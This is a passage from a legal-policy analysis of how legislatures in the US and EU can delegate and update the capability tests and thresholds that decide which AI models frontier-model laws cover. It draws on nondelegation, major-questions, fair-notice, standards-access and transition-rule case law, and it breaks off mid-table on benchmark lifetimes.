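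Congress must also give more guidance when it delegates more power. It needs to give little or none when an agency defines a narrow technical term, but much more when an agency's rules affect the whole economy. A reporting duty for a dozen AI developers would therefore need less guidance than a licensing system for most AI models.

Putting a number in the statute would not necessarily help. Consumers' Research argued that Congress had to set a tax rate or a limit on what the FCC could collect. Justice Kagan answered that a law allowing the agency to collect up to $5 trillion would set no real limit, whereas a standard in words could limit the agency tightly. Similarly, a threshold of "80 percent on any test the agency chooses" would barely restrict the agency, which could pick a test that almost every model passes or one that none does.

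### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

Some justices want Congress to decide more itself. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court narrowly upheld a delegation concerning sex-offender registration. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions, but may leave agencies to "fill up the details" and may make a rule depend on facts that the executive branch establishes. Walters (2022), in *Decoding Nondelegation After Gundy*, describes the dissent as a sign of deep doubts about the intelligible-principle test.

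The invented statute would probably fail this test, because the level of capability at which duties begin is a policy decision. If Congress instead covered any model that "can substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon, as measured by the agency's tests", Congress would have chosen which danger to regulate, and the agency would have to determine whether a particular model posed it. A judge might still object that the agency was deciding how much help is "substantial".

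Congress could answer that objection by naming a reference model to set the threshold. The agency would then only have to find the equivalent score on each new test. It would still have some discretion, because the score can depend on which models and statistical methods the agency uses, but these choices look much more like details.

Justice Gorsuch's test is not the law. He repeated many of his objections in his dissent in *Consumers' Research*, but only Justices Thomas and Alito joined him. The Court has since declined to hear a challenge to a law to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases. According to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, the Court passed up a chance to modify or replace the intelligible-principle test. Declining to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Court could still reconsider the test.

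The legal blog Notice & Comment suggests that the test survived because the Court has already limited agencies by ending deference to their interpretations of unclear statutes and by developing the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar point in his concurrence in *Consumers' Research*. For a law on AI tests, these two limits may matter more in practice than the nondelegation doctrine.

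### An express power to define a term

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its definition. The same case would be harder to win today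 because the statute did not expressly let the department define the term.

A frontier-model law could have the same gap. If Congress told an agency to "prescribe testing requirements for frontier models" but did not say who defines a frontier model, the agency would clearly have authority to decide how to test models. It would be less clear whether the agency could use the results to decide which models the law covers.

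Congress can avoid this problem by granting the power in plain words. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, give the example of the federal pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the agency's head "declares to be a pest". The invented statute also mentions the agency's tests directly, but a court might still have to decide whether "tests" includes an estimate based on training compute, or whether the agency may set the level by comparing a model with its competitors. A fuller version would authorise the agency to choose, replace and withdraw tests, and to convert the threshold when it does so.

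A related question is how much weight courts should give an agency's reading of its own rules. For example, a regulation might not specify whether a model may search the web during a test, and the agency and a developer might read it differently. The Supreme Court has considered a similar question about criminal sentencing guidelines. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch feared a ruling for deference would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent case law, but that his colleagues seemed less worried.

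### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political significance. This doctrine affects how courts interpret a statute, whereas the nondelegation doctrine can invalidate the statute itself. The Supreme Court first used the major questions doctrine by name in 2022, when it rejected a federal rule on carbon emissions from power plants.

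An agency that replaced a saturated test and kept the threshold at the same level of capability would have a good argument that it had done nothing major. The legal risk is higher if a new test greatly extends the law. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for covered models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a powerful new kind of model that needs little compute. A sceptical court might decide that the general power to update the conditions did not clearly allow this.

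The hypothetical statute would be easier to defend in that situation because Congress expressly chose capability tests. The agency could still lose if it set the level so low that a law designed for a dozen developers covered thousands of businesses.

The major questions doctrine may be weaker than it was. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. The other three, Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, used ordinary interpretation. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may prove less significant than it once seemed. He notes that Justice Barrett now describes her version of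 it as ordinary interpretation.

The doctrine has support beyond the three justices who used it in the tariff case. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in that case, had defended it for domestic matters in *Consumers' Research*, while arguing that it should not apply to national security or foreign policy. A majority could still apply it to a rule on American AI companies. An agency might get more leeway if it was testing for cyberattack skills as a matter of national security, but it could not count on this, because the three justices in the tariff case rejected an exception for tariffs that affect foreign affairs.

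### Tests set by private bodies

If Congress changed the statute to refer to "the current tests of" a named non-profit organisation, the law would be subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's power to let private bodies make binding decisions. A law review article, *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), observes that the Supreme Court has been far more sceptical of delegations to private bodies than to other parts of government.

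The Court set out the main rule in two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the law gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they controlled. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

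The Court also applied this rule in *Consumers' Research*. A private company manages the FCC's fund and produces cost estimates that help determine how much telecommunications companies pay. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and reviews its estimates, so the Court held that the company was only giving advice. The challengers objected that the FCC nearly always accepted this advice, but Justice Kagan replied that this did not matter as long as the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval.

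A non-profit could therefore write the questions, run the models and recommend a threshold, as long as the agency made the final decision. Letting new tests take effect automatically unless the agency objected would be riskier. The FCC's rules did treat its payment rate as approved after 14 days, but the Court stressed that the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the rate by then.

The Court also rejected the idea that two lawful delegations can be unlawful in combination. So an agency with broad but valid discretion over AI tests does not violate the Constitution just by also taking private advice. Justice Jackson, concurring, doubted that a separate private nondelegation doctrine exists.

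*Carter Coal* would be a bigger problem for a law that let the largest AI developers choose the tests. Those developers could design a threshold that spared their own models and imposed costly duties on competitors. California's SB 53 is different because each company writes its own safety framework, which does not bind its rivals.

A dispute over horse racing shows what agency supervision requires. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional because the body's rulemaking was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, or modify" the rules.

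This fixed the rulemaking, but the court still objected to the private body's role in enforcement. It reached the same conclusion in June 2026, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider the case (Thornton, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has upheld the law, finding that the private body "lacks the final say" over both rulemaking and enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). *Off to the Races* (FBT Gibbons, 2026) describes this disagreement as an ongoing circuit split.

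An AI law should therefore separate writing the test from applying it. If a private organisation runs a test and reports a score of 81 percent, the agency should decide whether the law covers the model, and the developer should be able to ask the agency to review the result. The organisation should not investigate developers or fine them on its own authority.

Congress has sometimes adopted future versions of private standards. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private collection of drug standards. Another law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate revisions of a private toy-safety standard into its rules, although the commission can reject a revision that does not improve safety. A law on AI tests could follow the toy-safety law. Congress would have to adopt future versions of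 a test itself, because federal regulations can refer only to a fixed version of a standard.

### State constitutions

State courts apply their own constitutions, and some are stricter than the Supreme Court about dynamic references. The usual objection is that the legislature has approved rules it has never seen. Another state, a federal agency or a private organisation can then change the law, even though the enacting state's voters cannot hold it to account.

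Pennsylvania provides the closest parallel to an AI test. Its workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). A worker rated below 50 percent could lose total-disability status and be limited to another 500 weeks of benefits. Because the law fixed only the threshold, a new edition that produced lower ratings would have limited benefits for more workers without a vote by the legislature.

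The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down this provision in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017) because the legislature had given the AMA no policy to follow and had not required it to hold hearings or explain its changes. The court accepted that the legislature could adopt an edition that already existed. In 2018 the legislature adopted the sixth edition and, in the same act, lowered the threshold from 50 to 35 percent.

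*Nondelegation in Pennsylvania* (Wecht and McIntyre, 2023) notes that the state's highest court, of which Wecht is a member, had struck down two delegations in six years, as many as the US Supreme Court in its entire history. The article attributes the difference to coincidence rather than a stricter doctrine, so it is hard to predict from doctrine alone how another state's court would rule.

In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency* (2023), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a rule that adopted California's vehicle emission standards "as amended". The state agency had assured the court that these words covered only "minor housekeeping updates", and the court interpreted the rule that way. A major update would need a new rulemaking. Under a similar interpretation, an AI law could automatically adopt a correction to 25 faulty answers in a benchmark, but switching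 to a harder benchmark would need a separate decision.

California courts ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy and given enough direction for carrying it out. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court upheld a local measure that tied Alhambra firefighters' pay to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. The average could change every year, but the policy of matching Los Angeles pay was clear, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much. A well-established research benchmark might have a similar safeguard, because researchers want accurate results however the law uses them. California courts normally read a specific reference to another law as covering only the version in force when the reference was made, partly because adopting future versions could raise constitutional problems.

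New York's highest court has been strict about outside rule-makers. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), it struck down a law that made federal industry codes binding in the state, including codes not yet written. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), it held that the state could not let the Jockey Club, a private organisation, license people in horse racing. The court has also limited what state agencies can decide. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a health agency's smoking rules because the agency had made policy compromises that belonged to the legislature, such as exemptions based on economic concerns. A New York agency would therefore be safer choosing an AI test for its accuracy than using the test to spare small companies the cost of compliance.

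California and New York avoid these problems in deciding which developers their current frontier-model laws cover, because both states put the compute threshold in the statute. The problems would arise if either state replaced that threshold with something like the invented definition.

### Essential elements in EU law

EU law is more explicit about what can be delegated. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a legislative act may give the European Commission power to supplement or amend only the act's "non-essential elements", and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Even if an American court found enough guidance in the invented statute to uphold it, the statute would probably fail under Article 290 because it does not define the purpose or limits of the tests.

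Whether an element is essential depends on more than what the legislature calls it. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must make political choices that require weighing conflicting interests. The Court also considered whether the rules interfered with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved.

The AI Act's delegation to the Commission is defensible for most changes of test. The legislators chose the most advanced models as the point of comparison and left the Commission to keep the thresholds and benchmarks up to date. Replacing a benchmark with one that measures the same idea more accurately probably changes only a non-essential element.

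A delegated act could still go too far if it amounted to a new decision about whom to regulate. For example, if the Commission adopted a test that ordinary customer-service models could pass, hundreds of companies would take on duties meant for the leading developers.

A separate limit, the Meroni rule, applies when an EU institution delegates its powers to another body. It comes from a 1958 case in which the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private-law bodies run a scheme for charges on scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the other body would then be making the institution's policy.

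The Court relaxed this rule in 2014 in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency. A regulation let ESMA ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) when the practice threatened financial stability. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation set conditions for using it, required consultation and made any ban temporary. An EU agency can therefore make technical judgements with serious consequences if legislation limits them closely enough.

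These cases also bear on whether the Commission could describe a method for choosing tests and leave the choice itself to someone else:

- **The AI Office.** The Meroni rule would not be an obstacle, because the office is part of the Commission. But Parliament or the Council could complain of losing its right to object if the office's later choices changed who is covered.
- **An EU agency.** Under the ESMA ruling, legislation could let an agency choose tests within strict criteria.
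- **A standards organisation or company.** It could recommend a test, but the Commission should make the final decision. The ESMA ruling offers less support here because it concerned an EU agency created by legislation.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI capability test, so the table below gives predictions based on these cases.

| Who sets the test | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
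| Agency or Commission, with clear criteria | Likely valid | Likely valid, if the change is non-essential |
| Agency or Commission, with no criteria | Doubtful, unless the rest of the statute gives guidance | Probably invalid |
| Private body, with official approval | Likely valid | Likely valid, if the Commission really decides |
| Private body alone | At serious risk | Probably invalid if it has wide discretion |
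| Leading developers, for themselves and their rivals | Probably invalid | Probably invalid |

### Technical detail or a decision about who is regulated

An agency defending its choice of test could argue that a test is only a measuring instrument. The legislature has decided that especially capable models need extra oversight, and the agency has to identify them. Legislators cannot check 500 programming tasks for errors or know which benchmark will leak next year. If they wrote one benchmark permanently into the law, it would eventually measure something they never meant to regulate. Replacing it would then carry out their decision better than keeping it.

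The argument is strongest when the statute fixes the level of capability separately from the test. If the threshold is, for example, the performance of a named reference model, the agency can publish that model's scores on the old and new tests, and a court can check that the required capability has stayed about the same.

A developer challenging the law could answer that the test often determines who has legal duties. Changing the harness alone can move a model across the threshold. The choice of which abilities to test matters even more, because using a cyber test instead of a mathematics test can change which companies have those duties. Deciding which companies pose the greater danger to the public is a political judgement.

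The choice of level can have an even larger effect. In the JRC example, using o1-preview as the reference model instead of GPT-4o would have exempted most of the covered models. An agency that can make this change without guidance has considerable control over what the law covers, even if it describes the change as technical.

Under the invented statute, the developer has the better argument because the agency chooses the abilities, the test and the level. The agency would have the better argument if the legislature chose the abilities and the level. It would still have some discretion in choosing the test, since two tests are never perfectly equivalent, but the Supreme Court has long accepted that agencies need some discretion to apply a law.

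### Drafting a safer law

The cases point to several features that would make a delegation easier to defend:

- **A stated purpose.** The statute should identify the dangers that justify regulation, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A general aim of "promoting safe AI" would give the agency and the courts much less to work with.
- **Mandatory criteria.** Each test could have to measure a listed ability, distinguish between models near the threshold and meet a set standard for errors and contamination. The statute should require the agency to satisfy these criteria, not merely to consider them. In *Consumers' Research*, the majority and the dissent disagreed about whether the FCC had to meet each criterion or could balance them against one another.
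- **A separate rule for the level.** The statute could let the agency replace tests but leave any change in the level to the legislature.
- **An express power.** The statute should state that the agency may define covered models through capability tests, and may replace those tests.
- **Approval of private tests.** An outside body's test, and any significant revision, should take effect only after the agency approves it. The agency should be able to reject or change the test and should make the final decision about each model.
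- **A fallback.** If a court struck down the capability definition, a compute threshold in the statute could keep the rest of the law working.

The invented definition could then become: "A covered model is one that at least matches the reference model named in this Act in its ability to assist cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. The agency shall measure this ability with tests that meet the criteria in this Act, and may replace a test by regulation if it preserves the same level of capability." The agency could still update the tests, but Congress would have decided which dangers matter and how capable a model must be before the law applies. EU legislation would also need to specify how long the Commission's power lasts.

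## Legal certainty for developers when the test changes

A legislature can lawfully delegate the choice of test and still treat developers unfairly, for example by applying a new test to models they finished under the old one. Developers take months to train a leading model, and they have to plan its safety work before they know its final score. American and EU law both limit how far a government can change the rules for people who could not have known about the change, but both leave governments plenty of room to replace a test.

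### What a developer needs to know

Suppose a law covers models that score at least 60 percent on a test. The developer first needs to know which test counts, and which version. If the test's owner corrects the answer key for 15 of its 500 questions and a model gains credit for all 15, its score rises from 58 to 61 percent. The law then covers the model even though the model has not changed.

The developer also needs the test protocol, including the tools, the number of attempts and the harness. Changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost ten points. The developer must also know when a new version of the test takes effect, and whether the law compares that date with the start of training, the model's release or some other event.

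*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the problems caused by unclear legal requirements. Some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others do too little by mistake and face penalties. The public pays for the extra enforcement and litigation.

### Fair notice in the United States

Due process under the US Constitution requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids or requires. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague and can protect a company from an agency that changes its interpretation without warning.

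The second problem came up in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The FCC had concentrated on repeated indecency, but then decided that a single expletive or moment of nudity could be a violation. It applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. The Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters, and Justice Kennedy called fair notice fundamental to due process, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*.

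The government argued that Fox had suffered no harm, because the FCC had not fined it and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it. The Supreme Court answered that the FCC could still consider "any history of prior offenses" when setting a later fine, and that a company should not have to rely on an agency's goodwill.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a test protocol. Suppose a regulation allows a model "standard tools" during the test, and for two years the agency accepts results obtained without web search. If it then decides that web search is standard and treats a model released last year as covered since its release, the developer would have a strong defence under *Fox*. The agency would face much less legal risk if it announced the new interpretation first and applied it only to later conduct.

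A challenge to vague wording is harder to predict. The AI developer xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing among other things that the law was too vague (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026)). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding a "distinct possibility" but not a likelihood that xAI would win (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)). xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

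The Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. In civil matters, the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should presume a statute is not retroactive unless Congress clearly intended it to be. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), agencies generally cannot issue retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it.

If an agency adopted a new test in September that covered a model the old test did not, it normally could not fine the developer for failing to report that model in June. It could require the developer to start reporting in September, because that duty applies only to what the developer does from then on.

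### Legal certainty and legitimate expectations in the EU

Under EU law's general principle of legal certainty, people must be able to know precisely what EU rules require of them, as Volpato (2022) explains in *Transparency and Legal Certainty of the References to International Standards*. The principle is particularly strict for criminal penalties, which need a clear basis in law. *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) shows this with a 2017 judgment. The AI Act's fines are administrative, but they are large enough that a developer would probably argue for similar precision.

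An EU measure normally cannot take effect before its publication. The Court of Justice allowed exceptions in *Racke* (1979), but only if the measure's purpose requires one and the legislature respects people's legitimate expectations. New rules can usually apply straight away to the future effects of an existing situation, such as the continued sale of a model.

The protection of legitimate expectations gives developers limited help, because it mainly protects those who received precise and unconditional assurances from an authority. Article 51(3) of the AI Act expressly provides for changes to thresholds and benchmarks, so a developer can hardly claim that it expected the current ones to last. It would have a much stronger claim if the AI Office had promised it in a letter to keep using a particular test until 2028.

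### The cigarette case

The main EU case on tests in legislation is about cigarettes. A 2014 directive limits how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide a cigarette may emit. It requires these emissions to be measured using International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, which it cites by number without a year.

Under the ISO method, a machine smokes the cigarette without covering the tiny holes in its filter. A smoker's fingers and lips block these holes, so the machine records less tar than people inhale. When the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it found up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

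In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation (Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd) and 14 others asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. They wanted it to use a different method, Canadian Intense, and to order brands that exceeded the limits off the market. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive's reference to the ISO standards was valid.

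In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a directive's reference to technical standards written by a private body. The Court's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) explains that the legislature may refer to such standards if the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. The directive's reference met these conditions, even though the standards had never appeared in the Official Journal. The tobacco industry's part in writing the standards did not make the reference invalid. The Court also refused to judge the directive by the studies the Dutch court had mentioned, because they were more recent than the directive.

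The Court held that unpublished standards bound manufacturers, which could get the official text from national standards bodies, but not the public generally. If the ISO methods did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to decide whether another method was scientifically appropriate and protected health adequately.

Volpato found this distinction hard to defend, because members of the public could buy the standards on the same terms as companies. National courts might also choose different methods, so the same cigarette could pass in one country and fail in another.

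The Rotterdam court then rejected the ISO method because it took too little account of blocked filters. On appeal, the dispute returned to the Court of Justice, which largely ruled this out in April 2026 (C-155/24). People who have had access to the official text of the standards cannot insist on another method, even if the EU has not published that text. The foundation had had access, so it could not use a different method to get cigarettes withdrawn. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) also requires access to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU to pay for it.

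In *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, the campaign site TabakNee objects that cigarettes emit two to three times as much in actual use as in tests, and calls on the European Commission to act.

These rulings favor a developer that relies on a named test. If its model scored below the threshold on a compulsory benchmark, later research showing the benchmark was faulty would probably not bring the model under the law. Someone with authority would first have to replace the test. The AI Act's reference to "appropriate" tools gives developers less protection, because a test can stop being appropriate without any change to the Act's wording.

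### Free access to standards, and secret questions

The requirement of free access builds on *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). In 2018 two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing how much nickel is released by coated objects. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell such documents. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice annulled it in March 2024.

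In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that four harmonised standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and companies may find it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance any other way. The nickel standard was plainly mandatory, because an EU regulation required companies to use it as the test method. Everyone must be able to consult EU law freely, so that companies can learn their duties and the people whom the law protects can check that companies comply.

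The ruling's wider effect is still disputed. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Court had not questioned their copyright, while the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the system (Euronews (2024)). The Commission interprets the ruling as requiring free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international ones. ISO and another international standards body have challenged this in court, according to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in standardisation*.

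In practice, access is still limited. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports that CEN and CENELEC had 3,614 harmonised standards in early 2026. The German standards institute offered 446 of them free of charge, to read online but not to download or print.

In 2026 a U.S. federal appeals court refused to stop the company UpCodes from posting ten building standards that had become part of local law. The standards' owner had since updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), but the law still used the old versions. Builders therefore needed access to the old versions, and could have followed the wrong rules if they bought the latest edition.

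Unlike publishing a method for measuring nickel, publishing an AI benchmark's questions can contaminate the test. EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold a document to protect public security, and this exception has no public-interest override like the one in *Public.Resource.Org*. The Commission could therefore probably keep questions about biological weapons secret, but it is less clear whether a secret test could then bind a developer.

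One compromise would be to publish the protocol, the scoring rule, sample questions and the reference model's score, but keep the live questions secret until the test is retired. Developers would know what the test measured and how, and outsiders could check the questions later. The cigarette rulings do not settle whether this would give developers enough legal certainty, because in those cases anyone who had the ISO standards had the whole test method.

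### One model under four transition rules

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January 2027, when the law uses version 1 of a test with a threshold of 60 percent. On September 1, a harder version 2 replaces version 1, with a converted threshold of 35 percent. The developer releases the model on September 3 and a modified version a year later.

The original model scores 58 percent on version 1 and 38 percent on version 2, so it is just below the old threshold and just above the new one. Such a mismatch can happen even after a careful conversion. The modified model scores 59 percent on version 1 and 40 percent on version 2.

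| Transition rule | Original model, September 2027 | Modified model, September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Test fixed at the start of training | Exempt | Exempt if it counts as the same model, covered if it counts as a new one |
| Test fixed at release | Covered | Covered |
| One-year grace period for models already in training | Exempt until September 1, 2028 | Covered |
| Reclassification of all existing models | Covered | Covered |

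Fixing the test at the start of training makes planning easiest, because the developer knows from the first day which test will apply. But companies may build on the same base model for years. If each modified version counts as the same model, a developer could improve it in small steps and keep using version 1 of the test long after its questions had leaked. A developer that expected a stricter test could also start training early to keep the old test. The law would need to define when training starts and how large a modification makes a new model. SB 1047 set such a threshold for fine-tuned models.

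A release date is easier to check, though the law must specify whether a limited preview or use inside the company counts as a release. But using the release date gives developers a reason to hurry. This developer could have avoided all the duties by cutting the last three days of testing and releasing its model on August 31 instead of September 3, and a safety law should not reward that.

A grace period removes most of the pressure on developers to comply immediately when a test changes. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included one for its first rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 had until August 2, 2027 to comply. The drawback is that a model classed as dangerous under the new test can remain exempt until the period ends. A legislature could reduce this risk by applying urgent duties, such as reporting serious incidents, immediately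 and giving developers longer to arrange audits.

Reclassification treats equally capable models alike. The invented model has the same status under reclassification as under the release rule, but a similar model released in June 2027 with the same scores would stay exempt under the release rule and become covered under reclassification.

If a new test reclassified a model that had already been released, its developer could start reporting incidents and assess the model's risks again, but it could not carry out a pre-release assessment or recall copies of any weights it had published. A law that reclassifies models should therefore list which duties apply to them, and punishing a developer for missing the others would raise the problem of retroactivity. Timing could also be difficult in the EU, because a new test could start the two-week period for notifying the Commission for dozens of models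 at once, including some that had not yet taken the test.

The right rule depends on the duty. For costly preparations such as audits, it seems fairest to apply the test in force on a model's release date, with a grace period for models already in training. Reclassifying older models under the new test makes more sense for a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because an older model with that ability is no safer than a new one.

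### Models that leave the regulated class

Raising a threshold relieves some developers of duties for their models. If the EU raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would no longer apply to models trained with compute between those figures. Models that the Commission had designated individually would presumably stay in the systemic-risk class until it reconsidered them.

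The amending act should specify whether a model that the new test no longer covers leaves the law's scope automatically or only after its developer applies. Automatic exit saves work for developers and the regulator. An application gives the regulator a chance to check the model, but could keep a harmless one under the law for months. The act should also state what happens to duties that arose before the model left. For instance, if a serious incident took place a week earlier, the developer should probably still have to report it and keep the records.

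A model can also leave the class by accident when the test changes. Suppose a model scores 61 percent on version 1 and 34 percent on version 2. Nobody has decided that models of this kind are safe, and the difference may come entirely from error in the conversion between versions. The regulator could keep such a model in the class until a second test confirms the lower score.

A buffer would keep models from repeatedly moving in and out of the law's coverage. A law could cover a model once it reaches 35 percent and stop covering it only if it later scores below 32. Small corrections to the test would then rarely change a developer's duties, but the developers of two models that both score 33 percent could have different duties if only one of the models had previously reached 35.

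Under a relative threshold like the EU's, a model may fall behind the frontier without any official announcement. The developer cannot tell from its own test results when this happens, so it needs a decision from the regulator or a public list of covered models.

### Drafting an orderly change

A version number fixes which questions and answers count. The owner can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint does not reveal the questions. However, even an obvious error stays in force until someone approves version 1.1. A shorter procedure for corrections would help, but a correction can bring a model under the law, as the example of the 15 answers shows.

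A published protocol should specify the harness, tools, number of attempts, token budget and rounding rule. It should also state who decides the outcome if a result's margin of error includes the threshold. These details make results repeatable, but the protocol will need updating as tools improve.

Running both tests for a while gives developers a warning. If the regulator had started using version 2 for information only in March 2027, the developer of the invented model could have tested the model before it was finished and seen that the law would probably cover it. The regulator would also find out how often the two versions disagree. But everyone has to pay for two sets of tests, and the questions have longer to leak before they have any legal effect. The law must establish which result counts, because a rule that covers models that pass either test is much stricter than one that covers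 only models that pass both.

Advance notice has a similar drawback. The usual 30 to 60 days before a US rule takes effect may be enough to run a test, but it is hardly enough to set up a safety programme. Six months would give developers more time to prepare, but also more time to train models for the test or rush a release. A regulator can reduce the risk of training for the test by announcing the tested skills and the protocol early and keeping the questions secret.

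A legislature also has to decide what applies if the regulator misses an update. A fallback like the one in SB 1047 gives developers a clear answer but can preserve an outdated rule. An expiry date puts more pressure on the regulator to review the test, but if the test expires without a replacement, developers' duties may lapse overnight and return a few months later. It works better to combine the two, so that a named fallback takes effect on the expiry date.

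### Stability or accuracy

These devices make change easier to plan for, but some developers would prefer a test that stays the same. A clear rule can be worth having even if it fits its purpose imperfectly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, which is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely above 55 and others dangerously below it. Each new AI test also means more testing and legal advice, which small companies find harder to afford.

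But a rule can be clear and still fail completely. The same article describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated devices for copying digital music in great detail but left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act did not cover the player, and acknowledged that this ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

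A stale AI test can be arbitrary in a similar way. Once it is saturated, whether a company has duties can depend on a few questions. Developers can look up the rule but cannot tell in advance whether their next model will cross the threshold, so the old test does not give them much certainty either.

Replacing a test mainly creates uncertainty for models near the threshold. With a good conversion between versions, a model that scores 90 percent on version 1 will also be well above the threshold on version 2, and one that scores 20 percent will be well below it. Developers of models in between can prepare in case the duties apply, at some expense, if they know the date of the change. With a poor conversion, developers of many more models will be unsure whether the duties apply to them.

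Bertuzzi saw the EU's outdated compute threshold as an early test of whether rules can be both adaptable and predictable. For capability tests, the best way to achieve both is probably to keep the required level of capability stable and replace the test on announced dates. The questions would change, but developers could still plan around the level and the timetable.

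## How often tests would need revising

How often a regulator should replace its tests depends on how long a test stays useful and how long a replacement takes. Several recent benchmarks stayed useful for 18 months or less. If replacing such a test takes another year, the law relies on an outdated test for almost half the time.

### How long benchmarks last

To make lifetimes comparable, the table applies the same criterion to every test. It counts from the month researchers first published a benchmark until an organisation that had used or reviewed the benchmark said it could no longer rely on it to compare leading models or track their progress. For example, the testing company Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs that set of science questions on new models because it is saturated.

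| Benchmark | First published | Judged no longer useful | Months | Source and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 1 to 4 | March 2021 | February 2025 | 47 | Hobbhahn and colleagues, "likely" saturated |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | May 2025 | 46 | Hobbhahn and colleagues, plausibly saturated |
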